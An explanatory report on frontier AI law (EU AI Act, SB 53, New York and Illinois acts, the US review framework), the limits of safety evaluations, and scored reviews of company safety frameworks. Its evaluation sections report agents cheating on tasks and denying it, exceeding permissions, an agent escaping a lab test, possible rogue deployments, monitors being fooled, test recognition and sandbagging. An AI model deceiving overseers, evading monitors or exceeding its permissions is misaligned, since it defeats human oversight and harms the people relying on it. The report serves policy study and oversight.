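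The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty excludes national defence entirely, as the organisation's founding statute has done since 1949. Each party can choose whether to apply the treaty to national security. A party that chooses not to must still act consistently with international human rights law and respect its own democratic institutions, which adds little to its existing obligations.

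South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, exempts AI developed and used solely for national defence or security. It therefore still covers products that also have civilian customers, as the EU's law does.

### Research and work before release

The EU Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service. Legislators wanted to protect the freedom of science and avoid slowing innovation. Other EU law, such as data protection law, still applies to this work.

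A university model that biologists use only to study proteins clearly qualifies for a research exemption. A model that a company uses to design its next commercial model is harder to classify, because the company is doing research, but to develop a product.

The Act does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which it defines as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that breaks out of a laboratory test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, does not obviously fit this definition, since nobody planned to test it in the real world. The Council of Europe's convention handles this better because its exemption for research on systems not yet available for use does not apply if the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

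A company's internal use of a model falls between research and release. According to the EU Act's preamble, a developer's own model does not count as being on the market if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a public product may well be essential to that product, while one that only proposes research ideas may not be. The Act applies to models and systems that a developer places on the market or puts into service in the Union, so it may not cover a model that an American company keeps on its own premises in California.

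For the most powerful models, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count a model's life from the start of its main pre-training run, and the Commission expects developers to manage the most serious risks throughout that life. It is unclear how this fits with the exemption for work before release, especially if the company never releases the model.

### Open-source models

The EU Act's exemption for open-source models is partial, and it stops at the models that could do the most damage. Normally, the developer of a general-purpose model must:

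- write technical documentation and give it to regulators on request;
- give information to companies that build products on the model;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law; and
- publish a summary of the training data.

A developer is exempt from the first two duties if it publishes the model's weights, architecture and information on use under a free and open-source licence. The licence must allow anyone to use, modify and distribute the model. The Commission does not accept licences that ban commercial use or restrict the number of users, so some models that developers call open do not qualify.

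Legislators reasoned that open models support research and growth, and that publishing a model already gives much of the transparency the documents are meant to provide. Publication does not necessarily reveal what data the developer used, so the copyright and training-data duties still apply.

An open model loses its partial exemption if it poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, although the developer can try to rebut the presumption and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The developer of a model with systemic risk, open or closed, must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

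Open-source AI systems, as opposed to models, have a separate exemption. It does not apply to high-risk systems, prohibited uses or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots.

### People who modify someone else's model

A company that fine-tunes a model could become its provider, the Act's term for the party with the developer's duties. Under the indicative test in the Commission's guidelines, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model.

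If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, a modifier would need to use more than 10^25 to cross the threshold. If a modern AI chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less computation. A fine-tuning run of 100 chip-hours would cost $200 and use about 1.4 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/70,000 of the threshold.

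If the modifier does not know and cannot estimate how much computing the original model took, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold in the rules. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model poses systemic risk. If it does not, the figure is about 3.3 × 10^22, a third of the 10^23 operations that the guidelines use as the indicative minimum for a general-purpose model.

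The test also misses gradual change. If five companies modify a model in turn, each using 20% of the original amount of computing, they together double the total without any of them becoming a provider.

The Commission's reason is proportionality, since thousands of companies fine-tune models and most make only small changes. A modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for its modification. The test is a reasonable way to find modifiers that have more or less built a new model, but it is poor at finding dangerous modifications. The amount of computing used is little indication of whether the modifier taught the model French or removed its refusal to discuss nerve agents.

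Even when someone falls below the test, the Act's rules on systems apply if the modified model becomes part of a high-risk or prohibited system, and criminal law applies to anyone who uses the model to commit a crime. But nobody has to assess the modified model for catastrophic risk before it spreads.

California has no specific rule for people who modify existing models. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and other material changes towards a model's total computing power, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that person has used or intends to use. On the most natural reading, someone who uses 10^22 operations to modify a copy of another company's model has no duties under SB 53.

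### Compute and revenue thresholds

Nearly all of these laws use training compute to pick out the models and developers that matter most. The American state laws add a revenue test.

| Law | Compute threshold (operations) | Revenue threshold | Main duties above the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23, indicative | None | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary |
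| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25, presumed | None | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million a year for full duties | Published framework, risk assessments, incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million a year for full duties | Very similar to California's |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Scope very similar to California's | More than $500 million a year for most duties | Very similar, plus a yearly independent audit |
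| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26, set by decree with further criteria | None | Risk management throughout the system's life |

New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models, according to a summary on JD Supra. The original act exempted accredited colleges and universities doing academic research. It also covered smaller models that a developer had trained on a larger model's outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million. A later amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The definition of a frontier model now rests on the 10^26 threshold, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing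 for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law is the first in any state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three state laws as otherwise very similar in scope and substance. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

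California's legislators explained their thresholds in the law itself, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025). They wrote that the state should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

The compute threshold already exempts most small companies, because 10^26 operations cost about $140 million in chip rental on the same assumptions as before. The revenue threshold therefore mainly helps companies that have plenty of money but few sales. A well-funded laboratory with no products could train one of the world's most powerful models and still not be a large frontier developer. It would have to report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements, and publish a short transparency report if it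 released the model. It would not need a framework or have to tell the state about risks from internal use. New York's original spending test would have covered such a laboratory, but the amendment dropped that test for consistency with California.

### Harms and incidents that the state laws define out

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

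- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The condition about human oversight excludes a large class of cyberattacks. If criminals use a model to attack hospitals and 60 patients die, the harm is severe enough to qualify, but the attack is exempt if they closely supervised the model at each step. Computer-crime law applies to the criminals but does not require the developer to have assessed the risk beforehand. Mass manipulation and harm that builds up over many incidents are also out of scope.

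The law then lists three exceptions. A risk does not count if it comes from information that the public can already find in much the same form without a foundation model, from lawful federal government activity, or from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The first and third exceptions limit the law to harm that the model itself adds. A California Assembly analysis lists the exceptions for public information and federal activity among late amendments to the bill. It also mentions an exemption for losses in equity value, which is not in the enacted text.

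The federal exception removes lawful federal activity from the definition of catastrophic risk, but it does not exempt a model or a company because the government is a customer. If the armed forces use a model in a lawful operation and people die, the developer does not have to treat that as a catastrophic risk. Unlawful federal activity remains in scope, as do anything a foreign government does and a thief's use of a copy stolen from a federal network. The text does not mention private contractors.

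The exception most likely exists because the Constitution bars American states from regulating the federal government's own operations. Federal law and military policy apply instead, along with any restrictions a developer can get into its contracts. Anthropic and the Pentagon have been disputing such restrictions in court.

Legislators also narrowed the incidents that developers must report. According to the Assembly analysis, the amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. Under the enacted text, theft of a frontier model's weights counts in itself as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. This seems a mistake, because the best time to warn the authorities about a stolen model is before anyone uses it.

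Under California's law, deception by a model counts as an incident if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers need not report deception that occurs in tests designed to elicit it. New York's definition has the same exception, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Both states also allow federal rules to replace their own incident reporting. California's emergency office can designate federal rules that are at least as strict, and a New York office can approve federal alternatives, according to Davis Polk.

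California's law partly covers internal use. A large developer's framework must explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that one will circumvent oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, a term that the law does not define and that Kwon and Casper criticised. The company must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

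The public sees much less. Developers have to publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving a third party access mainly for development or evaluation does not count. The summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law, and the state must restrict access to them. The AI law permits redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, and similar concerns presumably explain why the summaries are confidential.

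### Frontier models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 operations, the compute threshold in SB 53. They included some that advanced the frontier, and many used considerably less. Kaplan (2026) mentioned this in passing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to OpenAI's proposal to limit the pace of AI development by a measure of how well models predict text. As backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. SB 53 counts those stages too.

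These models are therefore not frontier models under SB 53, so Anthropic need not apply its legally required framework to them, publish transparency reports on them or report incidents that involve only them. Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer, because a developer qualifies by having trained one model above the threshold, and "most" implies that at least one was. Another commenter on the forum guesses that the largest Claude models exceeded 10^26, but Anthropic has not published figures for individual models.

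Other rules fill part of this gap. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is below California's threshold but uses eight times the EU's, so Anthropic has systemic-risk duties under the EU AI Act if it offers the model in Europe. Anthropic's policy covers all its publicly deployed models regardless of compute, but the policy is voluntary for any model outside SB 53, and the company can rewrite it.

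Kaplan's statement covered only released models. Anthropic also had three unreleased models that were comparable or stronger, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The best of them, which Anthropic was already using internally, scored 186.3 on the company's version of a combined capability index, against 179.4 for its best released model. Nobody outside the company knows whether the unreleased model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and so whether California's duties on internal use apply to it.

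The threshold may soon matter even less. Kaplan expects a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run, as 机器之心 also reports. A new company that did so would not be a frontier developer under SB 53, no matter how capable its models were.

Legislators had good reasons to use compute in these laws. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that it was then the most suitable way to identify models that deserve scrutiny, because it is quantifiable and correlates with capability and risk. When legislators drafted the EU Act, the first stage of training accounted for 90–99% of total compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, and using more compute at that stage reliably made models more capable. Developers have since come to rely on other methods, such as training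 on AI-generated data or on a larger model's outputs. SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention the compute used to produce such data. A company could train a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations, use it to teach a smaller one with 2 × 10^25, and release only the smaller one, which would apparently fall below the threshold.

A lower threshold would cover more frontier models, but also many ordinary ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. California requires its Department of Technology to assess the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Outsiders mostly can't do this now, since it took a voluntary disclosure to show that many Claude models were not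 covered.

### The federal review framework

The federal government has no equivalent of the state laws. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, created a voluntary review of powerful models before release. Officials were to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models.

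The published text of the order does not require a benchmark for biological weapons or loss of control, and no developer has to take part. Its stated aim is to strengthen security without stifling innovation through "overly burdensome regulation".

Officials presented the resulting framework to companies on 4 August, but its details are known only from reporting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) relied on unnamed people whom officials had briefed. They described a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but neither quality was clearly defined. They also said the framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts such models after release. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, which would leave earlier versions in internal use unreviewed.

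Reports differ slightly on which open models are exempt. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for open-weight models made by US companies, whereas Axios reported that open models in general were excluded. The difference has little practical effect because the framework is voluntary and Chinese developers have little reason to cooperate, as Axios explains in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The exemption may also be temporary. According to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), officials told companies that they were considering whether to include open models in the framework.

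The government has not published its reasons for the exemption. According to TechCentral.ie, the aim is probably to help American companies compete with China, whose developers produce many of the leading open models. If so, the policy puts competitiveness ahead of security for models that nobody can withdraw after release.

Defenders of the secrecy cite national security and point out that the framework is still changing. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". This distinction seems right, since developers could train a model to score below a published cyber threshold, but knowing whether open models are exempt wouldn't help anyone do much harm. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that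 it remained unclear, among other things, which models it covers.

Some open models are still subject to state law. California's SB 53 has no open-source exemption, and its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. An American company that published the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a transparency report, even if federal officials never reviewed the model. If the company's revenue exceeded $500 million, the report would also have to summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk.

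## What safety evaluations do not test

Company frameworks and the EU AI Act rely on tests that each cover one version of a model in one setting, with a particular set of tools and safeguards, level of effort, language and kind of user. Any conclusion about other versions or conditions is an inference and may be wrong.

### From one result to a wider claim

A system card is a developer's safety report on a model it releases. OpenAI is fairly open in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) about what its tests can't establish.

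The scores apply to the versions that OpenAI tested. Within a month of publishing the card, the company added appendices on two related models and on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. These agents can do things that a chatbot using the same model cannot, so the original scores don't show whether they are safe. OpenAI also advises against comparing most scores directly with those in earlier cards, because it keeps changing its tests, graders and policies.

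OpenAI tested Astra's responses to harmful requests without the extra safeguards that surround the released product, and it chose cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the error rates do not estimate how often Astra fails in ordinary use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also switched off cyber safeguards when it tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. Both models found a way through the network, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect public deployment. The results probably overstate what someone could do with an ordinary account, and are a better guide to what a thief could do with a stolen copy after removing its safeguards.

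Developers also choose how long a model may reason before it answers. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which accounts for most use, and capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. Each choice is sensible, but as a result the safety tests skip the setting in which the model is most capable.

The chance of breaking a model's safeguards in one attempt also doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan, puts that chance at 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and biological weapons. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one break in 50 would be about 77% (1 − 0.971^50). Real attempts are not independent, since some requests will fail however often someone repeats them and a skilled attacker learns from each failure. In Gray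 Swan's public red-teaming, participants broke a model in 2.8% of attempts, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, did so at least once.

Testers also have to use stand-ins for the most dangerous activities. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation in which Sequitur Research asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. A reader can draw conclusions about weapons from this only by assuming that success would carry over from the simulation to a physical laboratory and from harmless organisms to dangerous ones.

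### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can check the assumption about physical laboratories. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological requests.

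The participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models, but no protocols and no help with the science. Their five tasks were using a pipette accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a type of virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks model reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

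The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did, which was not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

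That is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

There are also several questions that the trial cannot answer, even approximately:

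- It did not test experts. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which a trained biologist might notice and correct. OpenAI's Critical threshold for weapons and Anthropic's threshold for novel ones both concern more skilled people than these.
- It did not test later models. GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last two weeks or so, and nobody in the trial used a 2026 model or an agent that could operate laboratory equipment.
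- It did not test a whole project. Participants did not have to buy materials, equip a laboratory or join the steps together, and the DNA task was simpler than real work. Nor did they have to make a pathogen more dangerous.
- It did not test highly practised AI users. 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, although using the models more did not predict success in cell culture.

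Some of these omissions make the trial's result too reassuring, and others make it too alarming. For example, the trial may overstate the risk because a novice who could grow cells in a fully stocked laboratory might never manage to set one up. The omission of experts and later models is more worrying, because an average across novices is weak evidence about the few people most able to cause a disaster. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

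### Single replies and whole tasks

Many standard benchmarks do not involve carrying out a task. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how chatbots respond to prompts in 12 categories of hazard. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, version 1.1 produces safety grades that organisations can use immediately in decisions. It covers only "single turn" conversations, which consist of one prompt and one reply, and only hazards arising from the content of the reply. MLCommons explicitly excludes hazards that need a longer context or repeated interaction, such as bias. Version 1.0 supported only English, with other languages to follow.

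A chatbot could therefore earn a high grade and still reveal a dangerous procedure across ten innocent-looking questions. The safety of even a single reply depends on the user's intent. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several frontier models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" under standard use, but every model tested did worse on prompts designed to defeat its safeguards.

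MLCommons is clear about these limits, so the benchmark itself is not misleading. But using its grade to choose a model for an agent is a problem, because the benchmark was never meant to assess that use.

Gray Swan tests agents with a tracker, launched in December 2026, that measures how often 20 models cheat while completing ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that testers run each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

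GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so it can hide a weakness in one of them. A model that cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%.

The tracker is less informative about severe harm. The reason for testing ordinary work is that a model that cheats when little is at stake may do worse when more is, according to *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). A high score is therefore a fair reason to worry, but a low score is less reassuring, because an agent may face stronger temptations or harder tasks elsewhere. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when AISI tested five frontier models on cyber tasks in July 2026, all five cheated and most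 would not admit it when asked. GPT-6.2 Astra did not exist then, so the two findings don't conflict, but rates of cheating on ordinary work may not carry over to hacking.

The wider tracker lists four areas of catastrophic risk: chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Nuclear weapons are not among them, and security appears under general risks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes the scores harder to game, but outsiders have a harder time judging how closely the scenarios resemble real work.

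All such figures depend on noticing the cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that testers usually rely on human inspection or AI judges, both of which can be unreliable. Efroni plants shortcuts in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This gives a reliable count of how often agents take the planted shortcuts, but an agent may still find one that nobody planted. NIST, the US standards institute, had people check each case of cheating that its software found, but it still describes its figures as a record of detections and makes no absolute claim about any model. The problem grows with the amount of material. METR (2026) had to delegate much of its analysis of the Hugging Face incident to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable".

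### Assessing companies instead of models

A test of one model at release also misses how a company uses its models internally, including the hundreds of agents that may be working on its next model. METR tried to cover internal use in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information on how they used them.

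METR studied whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

METR used an unusually broad range of evidence, including benchmarks, open-ended challenges, and incidents from public reports, private company disclosures and its own tests. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment or to benchmarks of how models tend to behave. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or seem to finish it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of an agent taking egregious action to gain long-term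 power.

METR's reassurance, though, depends on the company actively investigating, and a company that has noticed nothing has no reason to investigate. It also concerns only agents that run without permission, so an agent that stays where its operators put it but quietly skews the safety research they assigned to it would not count as a rogue deployment. Finally, it covers four companies in early 2026, so it is weak evidence about developers that gave METR no access.

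The most fragile condition is that people can read the models' reasoning. METR judged that monitoring would probably work because the most advanced models had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

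By September 2026, OpenAI had reported in its GPT-6 Astra card that the model had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. METR had expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and recommends repeating company assessments periodically. An assessment from early 2026 is too old to show how safe the same companies are in December.

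### Models that recognise tests

Every inference from a test to real use assumes that the model behaves much the same way in both. If the model can distinguish the two, a safety test may measure only how it behaves when it classifies its situation as a test.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves in 5% of other runs. If it recognises 80% of tests, the testers will measure a rate of 1% (0.2 × 5%). If it never mistakes real use for a test, its rate in real use will be 5%. Running more of the same tests would make the testers' estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

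Models have recognised tests for some time. Nolan (2025), in *I think you’re testing me*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. In 2026 Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, cites OpenAI's system card as showing even more signs in GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz thinks it is safe to assume that future Astra models will always know when they are being tested, unless OpenAI changes course. The published findings don't go that far, but the trend is in that direction.

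Signs that a model recognises a test are hard to count because the model may not write down that it has recognised one. OpenAI revised its Astra card to stress that one of its measures captures only what appears in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately underperform on a test without being caught when adversarial conditions set up by the company pushed it to evade the monitors. This is evidence that Astra can do so, but it doesn't show that the model does it unprompted.

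A model that recognises a test might still behave the same way elsewhere. But good test results look the same whether it does or not. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The fall may well reflect better training, but OpenAI later added to the card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should consider it alongside the evidence of test awareness.

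More realistic tests can help, because tasks drawn from real work should be harder to recognise as tests than invented ones. OpenAI ran Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and a monitor raised about half as many serious flags for misaligned behaviour as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts leave out any misaligned behaviour the monitor missed.

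### What narrow tests can establish

Evaluators can fairly reply that a test has to be narrow to be any good. If MLCommons let every tester hold a different conversation with each chatbot, nobody could compare the grades. Hong and colleagues could attribute a difference between their groups to AI because they kept so much else the same. A narrow test can be valid (it measures what it is meant to measure) and repeatable (another team would get much the same result) without covering every use of a model.

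A narrow test can also prove that a danger exists. A model that breaks into a well-defended network during a test has the ability to do so, whatever else the testers left out. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes a one-time measurement of capability as likely to be a lower bound, because people may later get more out of the model with better prompts, tools or training. If a model deliberately underperformed, its real ability would also be higher than its score.

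A model's score is a lower bound on its capability, so a low score is much less informative than a high one. A framework that treats a model as safe because it scored below a threshold is using that lower bound as an upper bound. Developers can try to correct for this by testing at maximum effort and without safeguards, as OpenAI does, or by leaving a margin below the threshold. They can also require evidence that a model is below the threshold before treating it as such. OpenAI did something close to this with Astra in August 2026.

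## What scored reviews of the frameworks found

A company can have a good reason to leave a risk out of its framework, but outsiders can check the reason only if the company publishes it. Most companies publish little or no explanation for the risks they leave out, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management.

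### Twelve frameworks and 780 scores

SaferAI scored the twelve companies that had published a framework, as they had promised to do at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Six other companies that made the promise, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had never signed up. SaferAI did not score any of these eight, so its study leaves out the companies with the largest gaps.

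The reviewers scored each of the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, taken from an earlier paper that adapted practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, and a firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two others checked the results for consistency. SaferAI published the reasoning behind the scores, so readers can judge it for themselves.

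Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap to 100% by making commitments that at least one of them has already made. The rest of the gap is partly due to a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third.

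### Whether companies explain what they leave out

For the criterion on exclusions, the reviewers start from a list of risks that are prominent in the research literature: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; automated AI research; and loss of control. A framework can satisfy the criterion in two ways. It can cover the whole list and divide loss of control into more specific dangers, in which case it has nothing to justify. Or it can give a strong reason for each omission, supported by at least one of the following:

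- academic literature or scientific consensus;
- the company's own analysis of the threat, if it is open about that analysis; or
- validation by named outside experts, with their reasons.

A company earns further credit if it names risks that it may monitor later and specifies what would bring them into scope.

| Company | Overall score | Covers known risks | Justifies exclusions | Looks for unknown risks |
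|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 25% | 7% |
| Meta | 21% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 25% | 10% | 7% |
| Magic | 11% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

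Five companies scored 0% for justifying their exclusions, and four scored 10%. Amazon's framework, for example, covers weapons, cyberattacks and automated research, but the reviewers found no explanation of why it omits manipulation or loss of control.

Anthropic scored 25% because it gave reasons for some of its decisions about which risks to cover or prioritise. A footnote acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but said the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. The reviewers answered that a company should study a poorly understood risk more closely rather than dismiss it. Anthropic gave cyberattacks a lower priority partly because defenders might be able to use the same capabilities, and the reviewers wanted more detail on this reasoning. They found no reason given for omitting loss of control, though they would have expected the experts Anthropic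 consulted and the research it commissioned to raise that risk.

Cohere was more explicit than either company but still scored only 10%. It rejected radiological and nuclear risks, and AI that acts or replicates by itself, arguing that the methods used to study their likelihood are immature. The reviewers objected that Cohere did not explain how it reached this decision or what would change it. That objection is fair, but Cohere gave a reason that readers can dispute, while Amazon gave none.

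OpenAI scored highest, at 50%. It published its five criteria for tracking a risk but, according to the reviewers, did not explain why the excluded categories fail them. Google DeepMind's 10% is harder to understand. The reviewers credit it with covering all four risk domains they suggested and with breaking down loss of control, which seems to be the first way of satisfying the criterion. They may have thought the coverage incomplete, since they gave it 75%.

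Such scores depend a good deal on judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (July 2025) lists earlier scores on the same criterion: 10% for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 0% for Meta and xAI. By December, OpenAI's score had risen to 50%, although the company had not revised its framework since April. Unless the July score was for the previous version, only the assessment had changed. SaferAI accepts that reasonable evaluators could disagree about individual scores.

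How well a company justifies its exclusions barely affects its overall score. The criterion makes up half of a group that carries 40% of one of the four parts, so it contributes 5% of the total (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25). If Amazon had justified every omission perfectly, its overall score would have risen from 18% to 23%.

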